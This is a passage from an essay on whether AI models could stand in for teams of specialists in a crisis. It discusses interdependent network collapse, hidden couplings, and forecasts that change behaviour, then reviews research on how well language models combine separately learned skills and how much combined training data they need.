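In a theoretical model, connecting two well-understood systems can greatly change their behavior. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models pairs such as a power grid and the communication network that controls it. The power stations need instructions from the communication network, whose computers need electricity from the grid.

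In the model, each network has a very large number of randomly linked nodes, and every node in one network depends on exactly one node in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the main connected cluster of its own network. If some power stations are removed at random, their partner computers fail. Other power stations lose their connection to the main cluster, so they and their partners fail too. Losing those computers cuts off others, and the damage passes back and forth until no more nodes fail.

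Let *k* be the average number of links per node, *p* the share of nodes left after the first loss, and *P* the share still working at the end. A single random network obeys

*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*))

The expression in parentheses is the chance that a node has at least one link into the main cluster. In a coupled pair with the same *k*, a node needs such a link and so does its partner. The chance is therefore squared:

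*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*))²

The square changes how the system fails. When *P* is small, the right side of the first equation is nearly proportional to *P*, so a single network's working cluster can become very small before it disappears. The right side of the second equation falls much faster, roughly with the square of *P*, so a small cluster can't sustain itself, and the whole system collapses once the cluster falls below a certain size.

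A single network collapses when *p* falls to 1/*k*, and a coupled pair when it falls to about 2.4554/*k*. (The preprint's abstract gives 2.445, but its derivation gives 2.4554, which solving the equation confirms.) With an average of four links per node (*k* = 4), the single network keeps a main cluster until only 25 percent of its nodes are left, while the coupled pair fails at about 61 percent. If the pair loses 38 percent of its nodes at the start, 37 percent still work at the end, but if it loses 39 percent, none do. A single network that lost 39 percent would still have 54 percent working. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of the field, also describes isolated networks as declining gradually and interdependent ones as collapsing abruptly.

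Coupling can also make an expert's usual advice wrong. A single network withstands random failures better if it has a few hubs with very many links, so an expert on single networks might recommend hubs. Buldyrev and colleagues found that hubs make coupled networks more vulnerable to random failures when the average number of links is the same. A network with a few large hubs needs many poorly connected nodes to keep that average, and a hub in the other network may depend on one of these nodes and fail along with it.

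Critics of substitution can fairly cite this result, because even someone who had studied each network thoroughly on its own would have expected a slow decline and found nothing alarming in a loss of 38 percent. But defenders can cite the same paper as an example of composition that worked. Buldyrev and colleagues didn't need to observe a collapse to predict one. They derived it from the established theory of single networks and one added fact, that each node needs its partner.

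Much depends on the added fact, however. Real control centers often have backup batteries, and a planner who doesn't know how many have them, or how long they last, can't say where the threshold is. Even knowing the mechanism isn't always enough to predict the outcome. In simulations with 128,000 nodes, run just below the threshold, some pairs of networks collapsed and others survived because of small random differences.

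### Two meanings of "irreducible"

People who call the interactions in a crisis irreducible may mean that the separate effects don't add up to the joint effect, or that nobody could work out the joint effect from mechanisms learned separately. People often treat evidence for the first claim as if it supported the second.

The combined effect of several conditions often differs from the sum of their separate effects. *Accidents, Normal* reports that a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people in 1984. The US government later calculated that 17 releases in the United States over 20 years could have been as deadly. They weren't, because other conditions were missing, such as wind blowing toward a large population that had no warning. In the formula, nearly all of the harm at Bhopal comes from one high-order interaction term, and the effects of each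 condition alone are close to zero. Yet anyone who knows what the gas does, where people live and which way the wind is blowing can foresee the result without having seen it before.

The case against composition depends on the second claim, because a model that combines skills can do more than add their results. It can multiply them or feed one into another, as the epidemiologist does with the crowding figure. In the flood example, someone who had memorized only the figure of 500 infections couldn't get from it to 4,000. Someone who knew how infection depends on crowding could, if that knowledge held for rooms as full as the shelters. So whether an interaction can be derived may depend on what the adviser knows.

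Simon took a position in between, writing that "an in-principle reductionist may be at the same time a pragmatic holist." He meant that the properties of a whole may follow from its parts but still be hard to work out. In a crisis, that difficulty can be as bad as impossibility, because an answer that takes a month is useless to a city that has two days to act. But the difficulty is one of speed, so faster computers or better models can reduce it.

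### Couplings that nobody knows about

Connections that nobody has discovered are the best candidates for the second kind of irreducibility. Three Mile Island seems to be an example. According to *Accidents, Normal*, the plant's designers had not conceived of a reaction between water and the zirconium around the fuel. An adviser to the official in charge of the recovery was told that it would not happen. A model that learned from the designers' manuals could overlook such a reaction too.

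The example is weaker than it looks, because chemists already knew that hot zirconium reacts with steam and releases hydrogen, and US rules adopted in 1974 limited how much of it a reactor design could produce in a calculated loss-of-coolant accident. At most, the designers had failed to connect this knowledge with the accident that was happening. A model that has read the chemistry as well as the manuals might make the connection, since one of its advantages over a team of specialists is that it has read beyond their fields. Some other interactions that seem unknown are probably also known to people outside the team responding to the crisis.

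Other interactions really are unknown, as with the contaminated floodwater described earlier. The textbooks on the chemical and the infection might allow hundreds of guesses about how the two could interact, without showing which was right. The critics are correct about interactions of this kind, and more skill at combining would help only by shortening the list of guesses.

A defender can still reply that people can limit the damage from a connection without knowing what it is. Perrow himself proposed making dangerous systems simpler and more loosely coupled, or abandoning them. During the flood, officials could divide evacuees among many small shelters, keep some buses in reserve and send people out by more than one route. Each precaution takes time and money, and small shelters may be harder to supply. But a hidden danger on one route would then reach only some of the evacuees, and comparing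 the groups would help doctors find it.

### People who respond to the forecast

People create a different difficulty because, unlike a river, they can change their behavior when they hear a forecast or advice. For example, an announcement that shelters are dangerous may lead people to leave them. The economist Robert Lucas made a related argument about economic policy in 1976, that a relationship observed under one policy may not hold under another because people adjust to the new one.

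Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the infection rate in the shelters is proportional to how full they are and reaches 40 percent if everyone goes. Suppose also that people stay home in proportion to the danger they hear about, so that a forecast of 40 percent keeps 40 percent of them at home. Publishing that forecast makes it wrong, because only 6,000 people then go to the shelters and the infection rate there is 24 percent. About 80 of the 4,000 who stay home drown.

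A forecaster who knows how people will react to a forecast can include that reaction in the calculation, even though the interaction seems to be missing from separate studies of floods and infections. If the city announces an infection rate of about 29 percent, about 71 percent of the people go, and at that occupancy the rate is about 29 percent, so the published forecast comes true. It may not be the forecast that leads to the fewest deaths. Human responses are therefore no harder to combine with other mechanisms than crowding is, as long as they are known in advance.

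It is hard to know how people will respond to a hurricane and a pandemic at once. Pei and colleagues took their evacuation rates from earlier hurricanes, in which an average of 66 percent of people under evacuation orders had left, and assumed that evacuees would choose the same destinations and kinds of lodging as before. They warned that fear of COVID-19 might keep people at home and so increase the danger from the storm. Disaster researchers have found that people behave much the same in catastrophes as in smaller disasters, so forecasters can start from past behavior. But surveys of people who fled earlier hurricanes can't show how many would stay in a flooding house to avoid an infected shelter, because those people never faced that choice.

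## Do language models combine skills they learned separately?

A model may know every mechanism behind a crisis and still fail to combine them. The argument for substitution assumes that it will succeed (premise 3). Researchers can test this premise more directly than the other three, because they can teach a model two skills while withholding every example that uses both.

### A short history of the question

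In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested neural networks on SCAN, a set of about 20,000 simple commands to translate into actions. "Walk twice," for example, becomes WALK WALK. The networks did almost perfectly when the training and test commands came from the same random mix. Lake and Baroni then taught them "jump" only on its own, while using other verbs in every kind of command. Anyone who understands "jump" and "walk twice" also understands "jump twice," but the networks got only about 1 percent of the new "jump" commands right. Many researchers took this as experimental support for Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument.

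Accuracy rose steeply when Lake and Baroni added a few dozen combined "jump" commands to the training data. Other researchers later solved SCAN with specialized networks and training methods. In 2022, a team at Google reported that a large language model got at least 99 percent of the commands right after seeing 14 examples, when it first broke each command into smaller ones.

Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested a similar question on large language models in *Faith and Fate* (2023). They represented long multiplication and logic puzzles as graphs of intermediate steps and measured how accuracy changed as the graphs grew. GPT-4 got 59 percent of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, but only 4 percent of four-digit by four-digit ones. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were largely matching fragments of calculations from their training instead of following a general procedure,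 and that small errors at each step would compound. The point about compounding errors has held up better than the figures, which are now out of date. Models that write out long chains of reasoning can multiply much longer numbers, and models that can run code don't need to do the multiplication themselves.

Also in 2023, Lake and Baroni reported in *Nature* that an ordinary type of network could do about as well as human volunteers on a test with invented words. They used a form of meta-learning, training the network on a very large number of short exercises and changing the words' meanings each time. Because memorizing meanings was useless, the network had to practice combining the examples it had just seen. It still failed when the answers had to be longer than any in its training. Many readers took the result as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. A skeptic can reply that people understand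 "jump twice" without such drills, although people have had a lifetime of practice combining words.

### Practice on parts and practice on combinations

He and colleagues compared the two kinds of practice in current language models. They used reinforcement learning (RL) post-training, which is further training that rewards a model for answers that pass an automatic check. Their tasks involve structures that programs use to store information, such as lists and search trees. One atomic task is to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], which gives [1, 2, 4, 3] because positions count from zero. A composed task might add two steps, deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1. The model earns a reward only if its final list is [2, 5, 4, 3].

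The diagrams of the composed tasks have three shapes. Some are chains that repeat one skill, such as insertion. Others are chains that mix insertions with deletions, so the model has to switch between skills. The diagrams of the hardest tasks branch and merge, as does the plan for the flooded city. In these tasks, the model keeps splitting a list of numbers in half, summarizes each piece (by finding its total, for example), and then merges the summaries until it has one for the whole list.

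The main model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, has four billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. He and colleagues trained one copy only on atomic tasks and another only on composed tasks, for the same number of training steps. Both practiced on problems of length 5 to 10 and then faced problems of length up to 30. (Length is the starting size of the list or tree, and in the chains also the number of operations.)

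Atomic practice often made the model better at atomic tasks but did not reliably help with composed ones. It brought marginal gains on chains of one skill and little or no gain on chains of several skills. On branching tasks, the copy with atomic practice got nearly every step right when tested on that step alone, but its accuracy on whole tasks quickly fell to almost zero as the tasks got longer. The copy that practiced on composed tasks did much better on those and about as well on atomic tasks, though its accuracy on branching tasks also fell sharply with length. Two other models, with seven and eight billion parameters, showed the same asymmetry on chains of several skills.

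A composed problem with ten operations gives ten times as much practice as a problem with one, so the comparison somewhat favors composed training. The extra practice can't fully explain the difference, because on branching tasks both copies of the model had almost mastered the separate steps but still differed greatly on the complete task.

How a model is trained also matters. He and colleagues had another copy imitate worked solutions to composed tasks, a method called supervised fine-tuning. It did well on problems of the lengths it had trained on but much worse on longer ones, where RL held up better.

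The gains were modest when a task required a skill missing from training. For instance, a model that had practiced building search trees from single numbers had to build one from points on a plane, which requires splitting the points along one direction at a time. Training directly on the new task helped far more than practicing the old one. Gains were also modest when He and colleagues retold familiar problems as stories about clinic appointments or travel between planets. The second result matters for disaster planning because advisers learn about crises from reports in ordinary language, and somebody has to recognize the underlying problem.

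He and colleagues also ran a small pilot in which a model turned a user's request into one or more calls to software tools. Training on 300 single-call examples transferred poorly to requests that needed several calls, while training on 300 multiple-call examples worked for both kinds of request. But in one of their examples, looking up the weather in several cities, no call depends on the result of another. The pilot therefore tests whether a model can do several things at once more than whether it can handle interactions between them.

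### How rare mistakes in the parts can ruin the whole

He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with an upper limit on how often a model can fail at composed tasks:

failure probability ≤ coverage factor × atomic error

The atomic error is how often the model makes a mistake on problems like those in its atomic training. The coverage factor compares how often each context, meaning a skill together with the input the model applies it to, comes up in composed tasks and in atomic training. The ratio for each context is the average number of times a composed task reaches it, if the model has made no earlier mistake, divided by the context's share of atomic training. The coverage factor is the largest of these ratios, so it is high when composed tasks often lead to situations that were rare in atomic training.

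Suppose a context appears once in every composed task but makes up only 1 percent of atomic training. Its ratio is 1/0.01, so the coverage factor is at least 100. If the atomic error is 0.5 percent, the formula can't guarantee a failure rate below 50 percent. A model could fail that often if it made all its mistakes in this context. It would still score 99.5 percent on atomic tasks, but it would get this context wrong half the time and so fail half of all composed tasks.

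This is a worst case, not a prediction. If the model instead had an independent 0.5 percent chance of a mistake at each step, it would fail at only about 5 percent of ten-step tasks. Both models have the same atomic score, so a planner can't tell from that score which one they are using. Testing the model separately on the contexts that composed tasks lead to would help, if the planner knows what those contexts are.

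Longer tasks raise the limit on the failure rate even when atomic training contains exactly the right mix of contexts. The average counts across all contexts add up to the number of steps, while the training shares add up to 1, so for at least one context the ratio of count to share must be at least the number of steps. With 30 steps and an atomic error of 1 percent, the best possible guarantee is a failure rate of at most 30 percent, which is close to the roughly 26 percent one would expect if mistakes were independent. A recursive harness, software that lets a model pass parts of a task to other copies of itself, can shorten the chain of steps that a single copy has to complete. Zhang and colleagues study this as a route to compositional generalization.

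The limit depends on two assumptions that a crisis could break. He and colleagues assume that a model is no more likely to make a mistake on a step inside a long task than on the same step alone, which they acknowledge is optimistic. They also assume that atomic training includes every context that a composed task can produce. If a context is missing, such as a shelter full of infectious evacuees, its training share is zero and the formula gives no guarantee. Branching tasks can also break this second assumption, because they require a model to choose among several available next steps, and one-step exercises never require that choice.

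Transfer from composed tasks to atomic ones is easier to explain than the reverse. If a wrong first step ruins a composed task, a model that completes most composed tasks must get most first steps right. A first step is in effect an atomic task, so success at composed tasks is also evidence of atomic skill.

### How much practice in combining a model needs

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has. They wrote 25 functions that change strings of letters, for example by reordering or filtering them, and gave the functions meaningless names such as "func_16." They first taught each function separately to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion parameters. They then trained it with RL on single functions, on pairs in which the output of one function became the input of the next,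 or on both. They tested it on functions that were not used in the RL training.

Practice on single functions brought accuracy on them to about 90 percent, but accuracy stayed below 25 percent on pairs and was close to zero on chains of three or more. Practice on pairs brought accuracy on new pairs to 64 percent. It also raised accuracy from about 5 to about 30 percent on chains of three and from 1 to 15 percent on chains of four. When the researchers instead trained a model to imitate its own correct solutions to the same pairs, it never got more than 2.6 percent of the chains of three right.

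Practice in combining string functions also helped with arithmetic puzzles. A model that knew basic arithmetic, but had practiced combining only string functions, solved 35 percent of puzzles that needed three levels of combination. This is some of the best evidence for substitution in these experiments, because it suggests that a model can learn part of the ability to combine skills in one subject and use it in another. But accuracy still fell when models had to combine skills. If a model got each string function right 90 percent of the time, independently, it would complete a chain of three 73 percent of the time, well above the observed 30 percent.

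*OMEGA* (2025), a set of tests built from mathematical problems, gave a more pessimistic result. Models trained with RL on two skills separately often scored above 69 percent on each, but nearly always failed to generalize to problems that required both. Yuan and colleagues suggest this is because the training gave the models no incentive to combine skills, which fits their own results from training on single functions. *OMEGA* also distinguishes compositional generalization, which combines known skills, from transformative generalization, which requires a new strategy. Accuracy on transformative problems stayed near zero after RL in most settings. So even a model that can combine all its skills may not find a method it has never used.

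A small amount of practice at combining skills can help a lot. In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 45 million parameters from scratch, so the researchers knew exactly what the models had seen. The models learned to replace each letter according to a fixed key and to move the first letter to the end. In training they saw two replacements in a row or two moves in a row, but never one of each. They scored 0 percent on mixed pairs, and RL made no difference. When mixed pairs made up 2.5 percent of the original training, accuracy rose to 75 percent before any RL, and RL then raised it by as much as 10 points.

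These models were trained on two-step tasks from the start, so the switch between operations, not the number of steps, caused their total failure. But such a small model trained on two operations has had no chance to learn what switching is. A language model's training data includes recipes, repair manuals and many other texts that describe one kind of step followed by a different kind.

Ni and colleagues explain the failure with a formula. Let *Q* be the chance that a model answers a question correctly before RL. The usual training objective rewards correct answers and penalizes the model for moving too far from its original behavior. Under that objective, the chance of a correct answer in the ideal solution is

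*aQ* / (1 − *Q* + *aQ*)

where *a* is larger when the penalty is weaker. If *a* is 100, a question that the model got right 1 percent of the time rises to about 50 percent, and one at 50 percent rises to 99 percent. A question at zero stays at zero. Ni and colleagues conclude that this kind of RL amplifies what a model can already do and can't discover something wholly new.

The formula is less restrictive than that conclusion suggests, because language models rarely give an answer exactly zero chance. The penalty can also be extremely weak. With the weight He and colleagues used, *a* would be e^1000, enough to raise almost any nonzero chance to near certainty. The practical obstacle is that a model receives no reward until it produces a correct combination by chance. The formula also treats each question separately, but a model that learns from pairs it sometimes solves may improve on chains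 of three it almost never solved, as Yuan and colleagues found.

This may also explain a disagreement about whether RL can start the process. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model first learned to solve chains of two arithmetic problems by imitating worked examples. RL then extended the ability to chains of three to five. Without the worked examples, RL did not improve the model, even though it had the separate skills. *Select and Improve* notes the tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose model began RL on pairs without worked examples. But their model was a general-purpose language model that could probably already solve some pairs, so RL had a few successes to reinforce.

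The experiments suggest that a model must first practice combining skills enough to succeed occasionally, and that RL can then make the ability more reliable and extend it somewhat. A separate problem is how many combinations the training must include, since the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of skills.

### Longer chains when someone supplies the links

In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) combined ordinary mathematics exercises into new problems. For example, if the answer to the first exercise is 7, they call it X, add the statement "Y is 6 less than X," and replace the number 1 in a second exercise with Y. A model then has to solve the first exercise before the second. Because both answers are already known, a computer can check the final result.

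They trained models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on linked pairs and tested them on chains of three.

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy on chains of three after ordinary RL | After RL on linked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.27% | 69.39% |
| 8 billion | 46.42% | 73.73% |
| 14 billion | 70.09% | 80.35% |
| 30 billion | 58.49% | 78.38% |

The benefit depended on linking the exercises. When Xu and colleagues trained the smallest model on the same pairs placed side by side but not linked, its average accuracy on a range of standard tests was 24.8 percent, compared with 28.1 percent after ordinary RL and 30.3 percent after RL on an equal number of linked pairs. Telling the model the intermediate value also removed the benefit, so the model seems to have gained from having to find that value and use it in the second exercise.

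In another experiment they linked physics problems to mathematics problems. This raised the average to 32.6 percent, compared with 29.5 percent when the model studied mathematics first and then physics, and 26.8 percent when it studied an unlinked mixture. For disaster planning, this suggests that training on problems that connect epidemiology with transport might be more useful than the same amount of training on each subject separately. The suggestion is tentative because only a single number connected a physics problem to a mathematics problem in this experiment.

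Even the models without linked practice solved 40 to 70 percent of the chains of three, whereas Ni and colleagues found zero. The most likely reason for the difference is that these models had already read a lot of mathematics in which one result leads to another. A language model trained on ordinary text has therefore hardly learned its skills separately, even when its RL exercises contain no combinations.

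The problem also specifies exactly how the two exercises connect. So do the tasks with string functions and those in which He and colleagues' models applied operations to lists in a fixed order. These experiments measure the kind of ability a model needs to use the crowding figure in the flood example once someone supplies it, which is different from the ability to realize that the infection forecast needs the figure.

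### When the model has to find the combination itself

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the number game Countdown, in which a player combines a few given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. The player isn't told which steps to take. For instance, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. The researchers wanted to distinguish solving larger puzzles from solving puzzles of a familiar size that need an unfamiliar arrangement of operations, since other studies often mix the two.

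The researchers trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three and four numbers. Given 32 attempts at each larger puzzle, the models solved 68 to 75 percent of those with five numbers and 41 to 45 percent of those with six at least once. To test unfamiliar arrangements, the researchers removed from training every puzzle built on the pattern A/B + C, including its four-number extensions. The smallest model learned to use these patterns anyway. Before RL, it could already write such expressions but very rarely did so for the puzzles they would solve, so much of what it learned was when to use them.

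Some arrangements remained harder than others with the same number of operations. Models did best when a puzzle split into two equal halves. They did worst when they had to write down the first operation before working out a complicated expression to follow it, as in A/(B − C/D). When the smallest model offered a solution that divided one number by an expression containing the other three, it was correct 61 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for solutions that split into equal halves. The gap was smaller in the largest model, at 80 percent compared with 91. Park and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of planning ahead. A city faces something similar when it has to choose an evacuation route before it knows which shelters will accept infectious people.

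Having 32 attempts is useful in Countdown because anyone can check an answer with a little arithmetic. It is much less useful in a crisis. Even if one of a model's 32 evacuation plans is excellent, the city still needs a way to recognize it.

*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) reports less encouraging results from another task in which the model must find the steps. The model sees colored grids before and after a transformation and has to write a short program that produces the change, using a set of 119 basic operations. Ma and Anand removed two-step programs that a single operation could replace, such as flipping a picture vertically and then horizontally, which is the same as turning it halfway around. They also chose grids that no shorter program could explain.

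When its training programs had no one-step equivalents, the eight-billion-parameter model solved 18.3 percent of new two-step tasks in at least one of 64 attempts. When they did have one-step equivalents, it solved only 0.6 percent. So a data set can appear to combine skills yet teach a model almost nothing about combining them. Ordinary disaster reports may have the same weakness if the floods and epidemics they describe happened together but had little effect on each other.

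RL did not extend the ability in this experiment. After RL, a model trained only on one-step programs still scored zero on two-step tasks, and a model trained on two-step programs did not improve on three- or four-step tasks. Adding 250 three-step examples raised accuracy from 1.0 to 9.2 percent on three-step tasks, but only from 1.4 to 3.0 percent on four-step tasks. These results come from a workshop poster, so other researchers have had little chance to examine the details.

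The results conflict with the longer chains that Yuan and colleagues and Xu and colleagues obtained, but differences between the tasks could explain this. Each added step gives the model one more thing to do when the problem lists the steps, but multiplies the possible sequences when the model has to find them. With 119 operations, there are at most 14,161 ordered pairs and about 1.7 million ordered triples (fewer in practice, because some operations don't fit together). Countdown falls in between, since it also requires a search but has only four operations. If this explanation is right, practice in combining skills extends to longer chains most easily when someone has already worked out how the parts connect.

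*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) studies skills that a model learns from examples in its prompt instead of through further training. Success depended heavily on whether the model recognized that a task combined basic skills and matched each skill to the right step. An emergency manager could help with both by describing how the parts of the crisis affect one another, but then the manager would have found the interaction and the model would only have to work out its consequences.

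### What leading models have already seen

All the models these researchers trained are small by current standards, with at most 32 billion parameters, and nearly all the tasks are formal, with answers a computer can check. The leading language models have learned from far more text and much more RL practice on tasks with many steps. They have certainly had some practice in combining skills, so the complete failures of models with no such practice are weak evidence about them. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, gives more direct support for optimism. It reports that RL greatly improves language models on tasks that need unfamiliar recombinations of familiar steps.

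Leading models are also hard to test because their training is so broad. Yuan and colleagues invented functions with meaningless names to rule out the possibility that the combinations had appeared in the model's training. Nobody can do the same with logistics, epidemiology and negotiation. A model that gives good advice about evacuating people from a hurricane during a pandemic may have combined its knowledge of the two, or it may have drawn on the many articles that researchers and emergency agencies published on the subject in 2020. The difference doesn't matter to a city facing this particular problem, but it would matter a great deal if the city faced a combination that nobody had written about.

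## How many combinations must training contain before the rest follow?

Instead of covering every crisis or teaching each skill alone, training may only have to contain enough combinations of factors for a model to work out the others. How many it needs depends on what the model can infer from the combinations it has seen, so it helps to start with a learner that can infer very little.

### A learner that only swaps

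Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, describe such a learner. It generalizes only by swapping one fragment of a problem for another that it has seen give the same results in the same contexts. Its coverage consists of all the problems it can reach from its training examples through such swaps. Outside its coverage it has no basis for an answer, a limit that an earlier version of the paper called the coverage principle. (This coverage is different from the coverage factor of He and colleagues.)

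Suppose a relief agency uses two tables to choose its transport. It looks up the hazard and the district in the first table to find the district's condition, such as "cut off." It then looks up that condition and the cargo in the second table to find the means of transport. A model trained on these decisions sees only the hazard, district, cargo and chosen transport, never the condition.

| Hazard | District | Cargo | Transport |
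|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | Riverside | Food | Helicopter |
| Landslide | Hilltop | Food | Helicopter |
| Flood | Riverside | Medicine | Drone |

Suppose a landslide hits Hilltop and the cargo is medicine. In training, a flood in Riverside and a landslide in Hilltop both led to a helicopter when the cargo was food, so the learner treats them as interchangeable and answers "drone," the same answer it would give for Riverside. That is correct, because both districts are cut off. Now suppose an earthquake has cut off a third district, Harborside, but the training examples pair Harborside only with blankets and never pair the other two districts with blankets. The learner has nothing to connect Harborside with the others, so it can't work out how to send medicine there.

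One shared cargo could also mislead the learner, because two different conditions might both call for a helicopter. Chang and colleagues therefore count how many shared contexts, *k*, support each swap.

To test the idea, Chang and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on randomly filled two-step tables, with 50 possible symbols in each position. The tables had no logic to learn, so swapping was practically the only way to generalize. With 10,000 training examples, the models did better on new combinations supported by more shared contexts. On combinations outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at about 2 percent, no better than guessing. In practice, the models needed more than one shared context. With 5,000 examples, a swap could already reach every new combination in the test, but the models needed about 20,000 examples to get nearly all of them right, roughly a third of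 the 61,000 combinations that the familiar table entries allow.

### What happens when the number of symbols doubles

If *n* is the number of symbols, a learner that only swaps needs about *n*^*c* examples of the two-step task, where

*c* = 2.5 − 0.5/*k*

Chang and colleagues proved this for large *n*, ignoring some slower-growing terms. If one shared context is enough, *c* is 2, so the data needed grows with the square of the number of symbols. If the learner requires two shared contexts, *c* is 2.25, and it approaches 2.5 as the number required increases. In their experiments, *c* was 2.26.

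Training on 20,000 examples was enough for 50 symbols. For 100 symbols, a model would need 2^2.26, or about 4.8, times as many, which is 96,000. The number of possible inputs rises eightfold, from 125,000 to a million, so the share that training must contain falls from 16 percent to just under 10 percent.

For real crises, the total number of combinations needed in training matters more than the share, although a defender of substitution can point out that the share falls. If doubling the list of hazards means that training needs five times as many combinations, there won't be five times as many past disasters to provide them.

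Longer tasks need more training data. For a three-step lookup, the exponent *c* was 2.58, so doubling the number of symbols multiplies the data needed by about six. These exponents stayed about the same in models from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Training the models to write out the intermediate results lowered the three-step exponent to 1.76, so doubling the number of symbols multiplies the data needed by about 3.4.

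### Factors that act in two ways

Suppose the district also determines whether a helicopter can land. A flood in Riverside and a landslide in Hilltop both leave the district cut off, but they are no longer interchangeable because Hilltop is too steep for a landing. The learner can safely swap only fragments that involve the same district, so it has to learn each district almost from the beginning.

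Chang and colleagues call this path ambiguity, because one input affects the answer along two paths. Under ordinary training, their models failed to master such a task even when given 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 combinations. One model reached 96 percent accuracy after 36,000 passes through the data, but it seemed to have learned a separate version of the intermediate condition for each value of the ambiguous input. A larger model did not do significantly better, and writing out the intermediate results helped but did not solve the problem.

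A single factor in a crisis often has two effects. For example, an epidemic reduces both the number of bus drivers who come to work and the number of passengers who can safely share a bus. A learner that only swaps would therefore do badly in the situations that critics of substitution worry about.

But a language model isn't necessarily limited to swapping. Chang and colleagues mention that a model can also generalize by using a property of an operation, such as that the order of its inputs doesn't matter, or by reusing one operation at several steps. They deliberately used random tables that allowed neither. A model that has read why landslides block roads doesn't need to see Hilltop and Riverside receive the same cargo before it treats them alike. These numbers therefore describe how many combinations a model needs when it doesn't understand any mechanism, and a model that understands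 some of the mechanisms should need fewer.

### Learners that know how parts combine

At the other extreme, a learner that already knows the rule for combining parts needs very few combinations. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a broad class of problems. Its example is a program that draws two simple shapes, one of which may partly hide the other.

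The training set must contain every version of each part that will appear in the test, though not every pairing. It must also vary enough to reveal everything that each part contributes. For example, if the front shape in an image always covers the same corner of the back one, no learner can find out what that corner looks like. If these two conditions and some technical ones hold, a model that uses the correct combining rule and fits its training data will also be right about every other combination of those parts.

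If the contributions of two parts simply add up, training only has to vary each part while the other stays fixed. With ten versions of each part, that takes 19 of the 100 combinations. But an ordinary network trained on such a set failed on new pairs, even though it reproduced its training images almost perfectly. Wiedemer and colleagues found that a network did generalize when the rule for overlaying the parts was built into it.

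The theorem helps the defender only if somebody already knows the combining rule, such as how infection depends on crowding in the flood example.

*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) tests whether an ordinary network can learn the rule by itself. Each task combined a few modules from a larger set, for instance 3 out of 16. With enough training tasks and a large enough network, performance on new combinations was close to perfect, and the number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. The paper also proves that a fairly small network can handle every combination, because the number of neurons needed grows only in proportion to the number of modules. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find such a network.

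They found this only when every module appeared somewhere in the training tasks and the modules were connected, meaning that no group of them appeared only with one another. Suppose a disaster record contains floods with port closures, and epidemics with power failures, but never mixes the two pairs. Several rules could fit that record equally well but give different predictions for a flood during an epidemic, and adding more cases of the same two pairs would not show which rule was right.

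Rare modules also caused problems, but a few very common ones did not. If this carries over to disasters, the small number of severe epidemics in the records is a problem, though the large number of floods isn't in itself.

Larger networks helped in Redhardt and colleagues' experiments but not in Chang and colleagues', probably because the tasks were different. Redhardt and colleagues used modules that always combined by the same mathematical rule, so a network could learn that rule, whereas Chang and colleagues used a random table, which has to be learned entry by entry. Crises probably fall somewhere between these two cases. Redhardt and colleagues caution that the process behind real-world data is mostly unknown, which makes it hard to say what training set would be enough.

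### More variety or more examples

Experiments with images suggest that a developer with a fixed budget would do better to cover more combinations, with fewer examples of each, than to collect more examples of familiar combinations.

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) point out that many plausible pairs, such as a melted apple, appear rarely or never even in LAION-400M, a very large collection of captioned images. They trained networks to name two properties of an image, such as its color and shape, while withholding some of the pairs, and report that accuracy fell by 27 to 95 percent on the withheld pairs. More images of the same pairs did not solve the problem, but a greater variety of properties and pairs helped.

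They also proved that two combinations for each value (each color, say) are enough if a network represents the properties as separate contributions that add up. However, their networks developed such a representation only after very varied training, so a learner may need many combinations before a few more are enough.

Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, found much the same in models that generate images. They used four shapes and eight colors, which make 32 pairs, and kept the total number of images fixed. Accuracy on new pairs rose as training included more of the 32, even though this left fewer images of each pair. More images per pair brought no consistent gain. When training included 75 percent of the pairs, the models drew every remaining pair correctly. In a related test that varied the numbers of shapes and colors,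 accuracy on new pairs was about 40 percent when each shape had appeared in two colors on average, and 100 percent when it had appeared in at least six.

Training on three-quarters of the combinations was not enough for some pairs of skills. When the models had to draw a given number of objects of a given shape, they got the shape right in only 10 percent of new combinations and the number right in 46 percent, and neither figure improved as training covered more combinations. Most of the images contained objects that touched and merged. How many objects fit in an image depends partly on their shape, whereas color takes up no room. This may be a small example of an interaction that the models did not learn from more varied training.

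Varied training also did not help the models handle magnitudes outside the range they had seen. When Sethi and colleagues asked for an object at a position outside the training range, the models also got its size wrong, even though the size was familiar. Accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to about 9 percent.

Both studies use simple images, where an experimenter can list every color and shape. They support training on varied combinations, but the 75 percent figure has no special meaning for disasters.

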